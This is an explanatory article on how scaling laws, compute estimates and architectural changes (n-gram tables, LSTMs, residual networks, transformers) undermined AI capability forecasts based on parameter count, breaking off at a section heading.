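# When Architecture Broke Capability Forecasts Based on Parameter Count

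## How a forecast from parameter count works

A forecast from parameter count estimates what a future AI system will be able to do from the number of parameters it will have. A forecaster plots the parameter counts of past systems against some measure of their performance, draws a curve through the points and extends it to sizes that nobody has built. The method became popular around 2020, when language models were growing several-fold a year and the bigger ones kept doing better. Many forecasters have since replaced parameter count with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Some governments have written amounts of compute into law as a sign of possible danger.

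Curves of this kind describe systems with similar designs. But the design of neural networks has changed several times, and after a change the same number of parameters or operations may produce a different level of ability. Whether that invalidates a forecast depends on which part of its reasoning relied on the old design.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Most of its computation is multiplication by adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The architecture is the design that determines which computations the network performs and how information passes between them. The dominant architecture for text is the transformer, in which each position in the text can draw directly on every earlier position. Earlier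 recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is the best known, read text step by step and carry a fixed-size memory forward.

Training begins with random parameters. The network predicts the next token of a text, and a program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This repeats for billions or trillions of tokens. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. It is 0 for a probability of one, about 0.7 for one half, and about 2.3 for one tenth. A model's pretraining loss is its average loss on text it has not seen, measured before any later training. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, equivalent to the uncertainty of picking among ten equally likely tokens.

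Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes from predicting the next token, and that the techniques developers apply afterwards mostly harness what the predictor already has. The essay proposes perplexity as a common measure for the industry.

### From parameters to compute

The cost of a training run follows, to a good approximation, from two numbers:

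C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six by counting operations per token. Passing a token through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token.

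For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text, C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²² operations. These proportions are realistic. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated that a 10-billion-parameter transformer makes the best use of its compute with about 205 billion tokens and 1.23 × 10²² operations.

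The formula omits the operations that transformers spend comparing positions in the text with one another. The number of these operations rises with the length of the text, but Kaplan and colleagues left them out because it was small for the models they studied. Researchers also count N differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that translate tokens into numbers at the network's entrance, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them, which makes a real difference in small models.

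### From compute to loss

Loss falls as compute grows, and over a wide range it falls along a curve of a simple shape:

L = E + kC^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no predictor could remove because human writing is not fully predictable. The coefficient k sets the starting level of the curve, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast the loss falls. Researchers call a fitted curve like this a scaling law. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted one to small transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and got E = 1.9, k = 86.2 and a = 0.093.

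With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss, L − E, by 10^(−0.093), or 0.807, a cut of about 19%. A loss of 2.9, of which 1.0 is reducible, would fall to about 2.71. The percentage cut is the same from any starting point on the curve, which is why the law appeals to forecasters. The constant cut also means that halving the reducible loss always takes about 1,700 times the compute.

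Underneath this curve lies another with parameters and tokens as separate quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the middle term is the penalty for having only N parameters and the last is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the example model this gives 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28, a loss of about 2.13. Now suppose that a developer keeps the 200 billion tokens and adds parameters without end. The 0.16 shrinks towards nothing, the 0.28 stays where it is, and the loss never gets below 1.97. A curve in parameters alone therefore carries a hidden assumption about data.

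If the developer instead splits every compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, both penalties shrink in proportion to the same power of C, and the longer formula reduces to the shorter one. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) sets out the algebra, which gives a compute exponent of αβ/(α + β), or 0.154 with Hoffmann's constants.

That is much steeper than 0.093, a cut of 30% rather than 19% for each tenfold increase in compute, though both figures come from transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point to differences in the training text and in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect the exponent to depend on the data. In its account, a network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and makes a separate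 prediction in each. If the data vary along d independent dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the exponent shrinks as d grows. In the paper's experiments with image data, switching datasets or adding noise changed the exponent strongly, so two exponents are comparable only if they come from the same data.

### The chain of inference

A forecast that warns of danger based on a model's parameter count makes five inferences: from parameters to compute, from compute to loss, from loss to ability, from the bare model's ability to its ability in use, and from ability to danger. Each holds only as long as certain other conditions stay the same.

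A forecaster who estimates training compute from parameter count has to know the number of training tokens per parameter and assume that every parameter is used for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so their total parameter count overstates the compute they use.

A forecast of loss from compute assumes that the architecture, text, tokenizer, training recipe and division of the budget between parameters and tokens all stay fixed. Kaplan and colleagues gave people some reason not to worry about architecture when they found that a transformer's proportions hardly affect its loss once its parameter count is set. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This result applies only to the proportions of transformers, though it is easy to misread as applying to design in general. Long extrapolations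 are unreliable even when the design stays the same. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

Forecasting ability from loss means assuming that two models with the same loss have roughly the same skills. But loss is an average over every kind of text, and a given skill may depend on only a small part of that text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of two models, lower loss went with a higher overall test score but not with a better score in every subject, which matters when forecasting one particular skill. Their model Chinchilla had a lower loss than its predecessor Gopher on every collection of text in a large test set, and it correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%. Of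 the 57 subjects in that test, Chinchilla improved on 51 and did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

A bare model only continues text. People use it after further training, with instructions, perhaps with tools, and with some amount of computation to spend on each answer. A forecast of loss holds all of this fixed. After pretraining, for example, a model may go through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on this later stage. Tools can matter as much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive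 retraining*, cite Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, and the extra training took about 0.1% as much compute as the original run.

Finally, danger depends on factors outside the model, including who has access to it, what equipment they connect it to, which safeguards are in place and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. Davidson and colleagues mention an experiment that connected a model to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals without changing the model's loss.

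### Three ways to be wrong

A forecast can have the right exponent but the wrong coefficient k, which sets the starting level. Its prediction of reducible loss is then off by the same percentage at every scale. This happens when developers train a model on many more tokens than is optimal for its size. According to *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), such a model follows a curve with the same exponent and a different coefficient. Measuring one model trained this way is enough to correct the forecast.

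An error in the rate is worse because it grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. After a millionfold increase in compute, 40% of the reducible loss would remain for LSTMs and 28% for transformers. Anyone who extended a fitted LSTM curve would have been only slightly wrong about the next model but very wrong about one built ten years later.

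The rate of improvement can also change within one company's series of models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) looked at 13 of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because these rates are per year, not per unit of compute, they alone don't show whether the change came from better methods or bigger compute budgets. In either case, a trend line fitted to the years up to 2025 would not have predicted the faster decline.

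A forecast can also predict the loss correctly and still fail, because the loss has stopped tracking what people care about. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a model built to reason at length before answering. The two had about the same pretraining loss, so better curve fitting would not have predicted that o3 would score 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference.

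### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often express a new method's improvement over an old one in terms of compute. Davidson and colleagues call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train a model with the new method using C operations, measure its performance, and estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match it. The gain is C′/C. If the new method uses 10²² operations and the old one would need 5 × 10²² for the same performance, the gain is 5.

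Because scaling curves are so flat, a small reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Suppose a new method lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale. With an exponent of 0.093, the old method needs (1/0.9)^(1/0.093), or about 3.1, times the compute to reach the same loss. This multiple is the new method's gain, and it is the same at every scale if the two curves share an exponent. If the exponents differ, the gain depends on the size of the run, so Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute rather than a single number. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain rises with compute. Its gain could be 5 in small experiments and 50 in a large run.

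The measure also depends on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean a technique is as useful overall as five times the compute, because more compute tends to help with nearly every task, while a tool such as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

### Why people counted parameters

Despite these many conditions, parameter count had the great advantage that people could find it out. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected the sizes of 238 notable systems going back to the 1950s. When a paper did not state the number, they could usually work it out from the description of the architecture, whereas estimates of training compute were less certain. They found that the size of language models rose by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, and by another five in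 the next four years.

For a while, parameter count was also a good proxy for training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest transformers of the day, most of which were trained on about the same amount of text. The last column shows training compute, calculated from their figures with C = 6ND.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
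| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |

The shortcut is a little rough, since Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. Still, ranking the models by size also ranks them by compute, and because the amount of training data (D) is nearly constant, compute is almost proportional to size. Villalobos and colleagues describe a somewhat different practice, in which researchers after 2020 kept the ratio of data to parameters nearly fixed, so compute would rise with the square of size. Under either practice, someone who knew the parameter count (N) could work out the compute (C).

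As early as 2018, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* called parameter count a poor proxy for a model's complexity and hardware needs, and preferred a large model that runs fast on modest hardware to a small one that runs slowly. The policy proposal *AI Model Registries* (2024), which recommends that governments keep records of advanced models, still calls parameter count a useful proxy for overall capability.

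Parameter count has since lost both advantages. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same compute, which showed that developers had been dividing compute badly between parameters and training data. Many now go further and train small models on far more than the optimal number of tokens, because small models are cheap to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The leading companies have also mostly stopped publishing parameter counts. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to estimate them by testing how well a model can continue *Alice in Wonderland* and other texts that practically every training set contains, on the reasoning that larger models memorise more. For the 21 closed models in the study, the method yields only a lower bound on size.

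## Early cases of smaller networks beating larger ones

Very large parameter counts are older than modern language models. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models that stored up to 300 billion word sequences, each with its own number. GPT-3, released thirteen years later, had fewer parameters, at 175 billion. But the older models could only estimate how likely a few words were to follow one another. Within a decade, neural networks with about a billion parameters predicted text far better than models of the older type trained on the same data.

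Smaller networks also beat larger ones in image recognition and word embeddings before the transformer arrived in 2017. These stalled trends count as failed forecasts only if someone published a prediction that they would continue.

### Tables of word counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word by counting. With two-word sequences, or bigrams, the probability that word y follows word x is

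P(y | x) = f(xy) / f(x)

where f is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. If "cold" occurs 1,000 times and "cold water" 40 times, the model gives "water" a probability of 0.04 after "cold". A 5-gram model does the same with the previous four words and ignores everything earlier.

Longer sequences allow better predictions, but each added word multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary. *using google as language model* (Yuret, 2006) calculates that roughly 100,000 English words give 10 billion possible two-word sequences and 10¹⁵ three-word sequences, or trigrams. The same calculation gives 10²⁵ five-word sequences. A table holds only the sequences that occur in its training text, so it has gaps. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) reports that after 38 million words of newspaper text, a third of the trigrams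 in new articles from the same source had not appeared before. Lecture slides from Columbia University put the share at 15% after 350 million words.

When a sequence is missing, the model backs off to a shorter one. In a patent application for their system, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) describe multiplying the shorter sequence's score by a penalty. Their version, Stupid Backoff, uses raw frequencies and a single fixed penalty, so it needs little enough computation to handle 2 trillion tokens of text. Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more refined method, also adjusts the counts.

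Backing off does not let an n-gram model apply what it has counted for one word to similar words. The Columbia slides use the example of "let's eat steak on Tuesday" and "let's eat sirloin on Thursday". The model treats steak and sirloin as unrelated symbols, so counts for one do not improve its predictions for the other. The only way to fill the gaps is with more text and a bigger table.

### The One Billion Word benchmark

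*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a collection of about 0.8 billion words of English so that researchers could compare methods on the same text. Its vocabulary of 793,471 words allows about 3 × 10²⁹ five-word sequences, but the text can contain at most 0.8 billion of them.

Size mattered a great deal for n-gram tables. The full Kneser-Ney table of 1.1 billion n-grams had a perplexity of 67.6, and cutting it to 15 million raised this to 243.2. Kneser-Ney tables are unusually sensitive to such cuts, but cutting a table that used another method, Katz smoothing, also raised its perplexity from 79.9 to 127.5.

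*Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) gives Kneser-Ney perplexities of 67.6 for five-word sequences, 64.3 for six, 63.2 for seven and 62.9 for eight. Each added word lowered perplexity by roughly a third as much as the one before. Extending this trend would have given a floor of about 62.8 for this training text, however long the sequences.

In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) reached a perplexity of 30.0 with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers later overtook. The table below combines their results with two of the earlier results.

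| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram table | 1.76 billion | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network plus 9-gram weights | 20 billion | 51.3 |
| LSTM, 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, no dropout | 3.3 billion | 37.9 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, with dropout | 3.3 billion | 32.2 |
| Best single LSTM | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |

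Jozefowicz and colleagues report that perplexity fell from 51.3 to 30.0 with 20 times fewer parameters. The arithmetic is right, but the 51.3 comes from a hybrid that combined a recurrent network with a large set of weights for word sequences, and those weights made up nearly all of its 20 billion parameters. When Chelba and colleagues widened the recurrent network from 256 units to 1,024, perplexity fell from 58.3 to 51.3 and the parameter total still rounded to 20 billion. The best LSTM had about 40% fewer parameters than the pure n-gram table and less than half its perplexity.

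Parameter count predicted perplexity poorly even among the LSTMs. Going from 512 units to 2,048 added about 1% to the parameter count and cut perplexity by a fifth. The count barely changed because both models use about 0.81 billion parameters for the vocabulary, with 512 at the input and another 512 at the output for each of the 793,471 words. The extra units enlarged only the recurrent part, which combines the previous words into a prediction and is tiny by comparison.

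The LSTM did better because it represents each word as a list of adjustable numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about "steak" carries over to "sirloin". Consistent with this explanation, the best LSTM beat the Kneser-Ney table on words of every frequency, and by the most on rare words, for which a table has few counts.

Some of the gains came from training methods. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, accounts for the entire improvement from 37.9 to 32.2. A simpler recurrent network of comparable size was only about 5 points worse than an LSTM, whereas an earlier recurrent network with 4.1 billion parameters had scored a much worse 68.3. Good training evidently mattered at least as much as the LSTM's design.

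The smaller model took more resources to train. Building the Kneser-Ney table took 3 hours on 100 processors, while training the best LSTM took three weeks on 32 GPUs. The formula C = 6ND does not apply to n-gram tables, since building them mostly means adding one to a few counts per word. Ranking the two models by compute, unlike ranking them by parameters, therefore very likely gives the correct order of performance.

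### What forecasters said about n-gram models

Several researchers published forecasts for n-gram models, and most predicted the stall. Rosenfeld wrote in 2000 that progress was levelling off and that the models then in use were unlikely to improve significantly, even if online text kept growing exponentially. He cited an informal IBM estimate that bigram models stop improving within several hundred million words and trigram models within a few billion.

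In *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System* (2008), Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini trained 200 versions of a translation system, built on phrase tables and trigrams, with up to 1.26 million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. On a standard measure of translation quality, the system scored about 7.5 on new sentences and about 11 on sentences from its own training text. It could therefore represent much better translations than it was producing, but the score on new sentences rose so slowly with more data that they did not expect any realistic amount to close the gap. In *Learning to Translate* (2012), Turchi found that each doubling of the data gave a constant gain, and thought this unlikely to change without major changes in the modelling.

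These forecasts were fairly accurate for the design they described, though tables of longer sequences kept improving past the IBM estimates. Google's *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2012) reports that speech-recognition errors were still falling with 5-gram models trained on up to 230 billion words. But the gains were small for the resources they required. Buck and colleagues (2014) built a table of over 500 billion n-grams and improved translations by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations.

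The forecasters were less successful at predicting the remedy. Rosenfeld and Turchi et al. both expected further progress to require knowledge of linguistics, and Turchi et al. called introducing it "an unavoidable step", but the LSTM had no built-in grammar. They also allowed that a radically different way of representing language might change the outlook, which is roughly what happened. Rosenfeld had described a 30% reduction in perplexity from a good baseline as rare, whereas the best LSTM's perplexity was 56% lower than the Kneser-Ney table's.

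Nobody appears to have used parameter counts to forecast what larger n-gram tables could do. The n-gram case therefore shows only a stalled trend, and researchers had predicted the stall.

### Deeper image networks

An image-recognition network passes a picture through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Adding layers adds parameters, and by 2015 it had also proved a reliable way to improve accuracy. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that the leading results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, all came from networks of 16 to 30 layers.

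"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" tested whether stacking more layers would keep improving results. It compared ordinary, or "plain", networks with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, trained on a set of small images called CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had about three times as many parameters as the 20-layer one (0.85 million against 0.27 million), but its error was higher, even on the training images. Overfitting could not be the cause, because a network that overfits does well on its training data and badly on new data.

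The 56-layer network's higher error is odd, because the network could in principle copy the 20-layer one. If 20 of its layers were identical to the smaller network's and the other 36 passed their input on unchanged, the two networks would have exactly the same error. So parameters at least as good as the smaller network's existed, but training did not find them.

The fix was to make "pass the input on unchanged" the easy option. If x is the input to a small group of layers and F(x) is what those layers compute, a plain network outputs F(x). A residual network adds the input back and outputs

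x + F(x)

Suppose the best output for an input x is 1.02x. Plain layers have to learn to produce all of 1.02x through several nonlinear operations. In a residual network, the layers only have to learn the difference, 0.02x, and if no change is needed, training can push their parameters towards zero. The extra connection that adds x back has no parameters and requires almost no computation.

On ImageNet, the comparison of plain and residual networks with the same number of parameters came out as follows.

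| Layers | Error, plain | Error, residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, residual connections make almost no difference to the final error. Increasing the depth to 34 layers slightly raises the error without them but lowers it by nearly three points with them. Testing only at 18 layers would therefore have shown little benefit from residual connections beyond faster training.

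Why plain networks fail is less clear than how to fix them. A common explanation was the vanishing gradient, in which the signal used to adjust early layers fades as it travels back through the network. Kaiming He and colleagues measured the signal, found that it had not vanished, and judged this explanation unlikely. Training for three times as long did not solve the problem. They suspected that deep plain networks improve extremely slowly, but left the reason for later work. They also found that layers in residual networks tend to make small changes to their input, which fits the idea that learning a small difference is easier.

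Residual connections may reduce the problem without always removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) tested simplified networks and found that going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse in plain networks and 1.51 times worse in residual ones. The plain figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the 44-layer plain network would train only with steps a tenth as large as the others used, yet it got the same number of passes over the data.

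Once the obstacle was removed or much reduced, adding layers improved accuracy again. On ImageNet, a 152-layer residual network had a top-5 error of 5.71%, the share of images for which its five best guesses didn't include the right label. VGG-16, a leading 16-layer design from 2014, had a top-5 error of 9.33% and used about a third more computation per image. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer residual network with 0.85 million parameters had an error of 6.97%, compared with 8.39% for an earlier 19-layer design with 2.5 million parameters.

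A forecaster in 2014 who extended the trend towards deeper networks would have wrongly expected 56 plain layers to beat 20. One who had seen the plain 56-layer result might have wrongly concluded that 152 layers would not work. Other researchers had reported the degradation before He and colleagues did, but nobody appears to have published a forecast of either kind, so this too was a stalled trend rather than a failed forecast.

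Kaiming He and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters without difficulty, and it classified nearly all of its training images correctly. But its error on new images was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network with 1.7 million parameters. The researchers attributed the larger network's higher error to overfitting on a dataset of only 50,000 training images.

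### A word-embedding model with 160 billion parameters

Also in 2015, Trask, Gilmore and Russell's *Modeling Order in Neural Word Embeddings at Scale* described a network with 160 billion parameters, nearly as many as GPT-3. They trained it overnight on three multi-core processors, and it was 14 times the size of the largest neural network they knew of.

Trask and colleagues built a word-embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the lists so that each word's list helps predict the words near it. Researchers then test the lists with analogies such as "France is to Paris as England is to what?", which a program answers by adding and subtracting lists. The usual method, skip-gram, does not use the positions of neighbouring words. Trask and colleagues gave every word a separate sub-list for each position relative to its neighbours. The sub-lists do not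 interact during training, so separate machines could work on them in parallel.

"Modeling Order in Neural Word Embeddings at Scale" says its 160-billion-parameter network overfitted but gives no score for it. A smaller version with 40 billion parameters scored 75.3% on a set of 19,544 analogies, slightly below the 76.2% of an ordinary skip-gram model with 7.6 billion. An older type of embedding model had lost even more accuracy when enlarged, falling from 76.1% with 500 numbers per word to 56.5% with 2,000.

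The best result, 85.8%, came from combining several models with 59 billion parameters in total, but size alone doesn't explain its gain over skip-gram. Most of the gain was on questions about grammar, such as plurals and verb endings, where the score rose from 71.3% to 88.3%. On questions about meaning, it rose only from 82.2% to 82.7%. The main addition that helped with grammar was a small component that builds a word's list of numbers from its letters. A model with lists of only 500 numbers reached 80.9% with this component, well above the 40-billion-parameter network with lists of 5,000.

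Trask and colleagues blamed the overfitting on having more parameters than their 80 billion training examples. That explanation does not hold in general, because He and colleagues' 110-layer network, their most accurate on CIFAR-10, had 1.7 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. A more basic limitation of the embedding model is that it stores a list of numbers for each word and has no layers to combine the words of a sentence into an interpretation. This was a handicap even at ordinary sizes. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), skip-gram chose the right missing word in 48.0% of test sentences, compared with 55.4% for recurrent networks.

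The largest networks grew from 11.2 billion parameters in 2013 to 160 billion in 2015. A forecast of ability based on that growth would have predicted a great advance in language, but there is no sign that anyone made one. Trask and colleagues presented the size of their network as an achievement in training speed and predicted nothing from it, so this is another stalled trend.

Estimating the training compute would have prevented the mistake. By C = 6ND, training 160 billion parameters on 8 billion words would take 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, far more than three processors could do in a night. The model needed far fewer because each training step uses the lists of numbers for only a handful of words. By a rough count from the model's settings, each word of text involves 20,000 numbers, and each number is used in comparisons with one real neighbour and ten random words, at about six operations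 per comparison. This comes to 1.3 million operations per word, or about 10¹⁶ for one pass through the text. GPT-3 had 9% more parameters but took about 30 million times as many operations to train.

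## From recurrent networks to transformers

The LSTMs that beat n-gram tables on the One Billion Word benchmark kept their lead for only a few years. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which soon replaced recurrent networks in nearly all large language models. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws to both designs, so we can estimate how wrong a forecast based on LSTMs would have been. In the main comparisons, the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and tests on small models show little of it.

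### How an LSTM remembers

An LSTM has a memory with a fixed number of values, say 768, and updates all of them after every token. Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, set out the standard equations. The central one is

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × z_t

where c_t is the memory after token t and the multiplication applies to each of the 768 values separately. The new content that the network might store is z_t. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new content to add. An output gate, o_t, then sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives:

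h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

Here tanh maps each value into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes the gates and the new content from the current token and the previous output, h_(t−1).

Suppose one value in the memory records that a text is about a court case. If the forget gate for that value is 0.99 at every step, 37% of it remains after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. Training can push the gate closer to one for information worth keeping. But the memory holds 768 values whether the text is ten tokens long or ten thousand, so new information has to share that limited space with old.

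*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of the preceding text a trained LSTM uses. Limiting the model to the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 of Wikipedia text, raised its perplexity by only 1%. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing them with random words did. The LSTM apparently retained the rough topic of distant text but not the order of its words.

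Khandelwal and colleagues also found that changing the size of the LSTM changed its perplexity but not how far back it used context. But their training sets had only 0.9 million and 2.1 million tokens, and LSTMs trained on billions might behave differently.

### How attention works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and lets each position use the lists at earlier positions. It multiplies each list by parameters to produce three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query encodes what kind of information would help at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position holds, and the value is the information itself.

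To update one position, the network compares its query with the key at every position up to and including that one. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length, d, which stops the scores from growing too large. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in the tables Q, K and V, this is

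Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax raises e to each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total. The weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The position therefore receives mostly the first token's value, and the calculation is the same whether that token was 2 positions back or 2,000. In an LSTM, the same information would have to survive every memory update in between.

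Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these lookups side by side in each layer, because a single average blurs different kinds of information. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both parts have residual connections like those that made very deep image networks trainable. A weighted average ignores word order, so the transformer also adds a pattern of numbers encoding each token's position to that token's list.

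By Kaplan and colleagues' count, a transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters. About 4d² produce the queries, keys and values and combine the results, and the other 8d² belong to the feed-forward network. Comparing queries with keys uses no parameters, so a parameter count doesn't show whether a network can access earlier text directly.

Parameter count still indicates compute after the change from recurrent networks to transformers. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, count about 8u² parameters in an LSTM layer of width u, and about 8u² multiplications each time it runs. A transformer layer also performs about one multiplication per parameter, plus the comparisons between tokens, which add little compute in short texts. The formula C = 6ND therefore holds roughly for both designs, but forecasts of loss from compute did not carry over from one to the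 other.

### Training in parallel

An LSTM needs h_(t−1) to compute h_t, so it has to process a 1,000-token text in 1,000 successive steps. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the time this takes grows with the length of the text, however much hardware is available. During training, the whole text is available, so a transformer can process every position at once, with a mask that blocks each position from using later tokens. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A trained transformer still generates new text one token at a time.

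GPUs are fast because they perform thousands of operations at once, and an LSTM leaves much of that capacity idle. On the same GPU, an LSTM trained by Stanić and colleagues processed about 1,460 tokens per second, while a transformer of similar size processed about 55,400, or 38 times as many. Their LSTM ran as a simple loop, so better software might have narrowed the gap.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation. From English to German, their larger model scored 28.4 BLEU and Google's recurrent system, GNMT, scored 24.6, each with about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations of training compute. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute. From English to French, the smaller model scored 38.1 to GNMT's 39.9, but GNMT had used about 40 times the compute. The researchers estimated compute from training time and GPU speed, so the transformer's advantage reflects both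 using the hardware more fully and learning more from each operation.

Those two advantages affect a forecast differently. An LSTM performs the same number of operations on a given text whether it takes a day or a month, so slow training alone does not change the loss it reaches with a given amount of compute, but it does limit how much compute a developer can use in the time available. A forecast of the size of future training runs based on the speed of LSTMs would therefore have been too low, even with a perfect scaling law.

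### Using long texts

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, to find out where the transformer's lower loss came from. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, excluding embeddings. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. This would be expected of a fixed-size memory, which has to hold far more by the end of a passage than at the start.

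The same experiments suggest why the transformer's advantage should grow with scale. A transformer's loss fell steadily from the start of a passage to the end, and it fell faster in larger models. Transformers also learned short-range patterns early in training and long-range ones only later. A small or briefly trained transformer therefore makes little use of distant text, and an LSTM can keep up with it. With more compute, the transformer gets better at using distant text, while an LSTM's memory limits its ability to do the same.

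### Different slopes in speech

Kaplan and colleagues gave no scaling exponent for their LSTMs. A year later, Droppo and Elibol, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, measured one for LSTMs trained on speech. They cut 23,000 hours of recordings of people speaking to Alexa into 100 slices per second, then trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next slices from the previous ones.

Both designs had the same irreducible loss, 0.306, which supports the idea that this loss depends on the data rather than the network. The exponents differed, at 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers, so halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a transformer. These exponents are not comparable with those for text, because the loss here measured the size of the errors in predicted sound.

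The LSTMs were better at small sizes. A developer who tested only small models would have kept the LSTMs, and a scaling law fitted to them would have looked sound until the transformers overtook them.

### Why the gap grows

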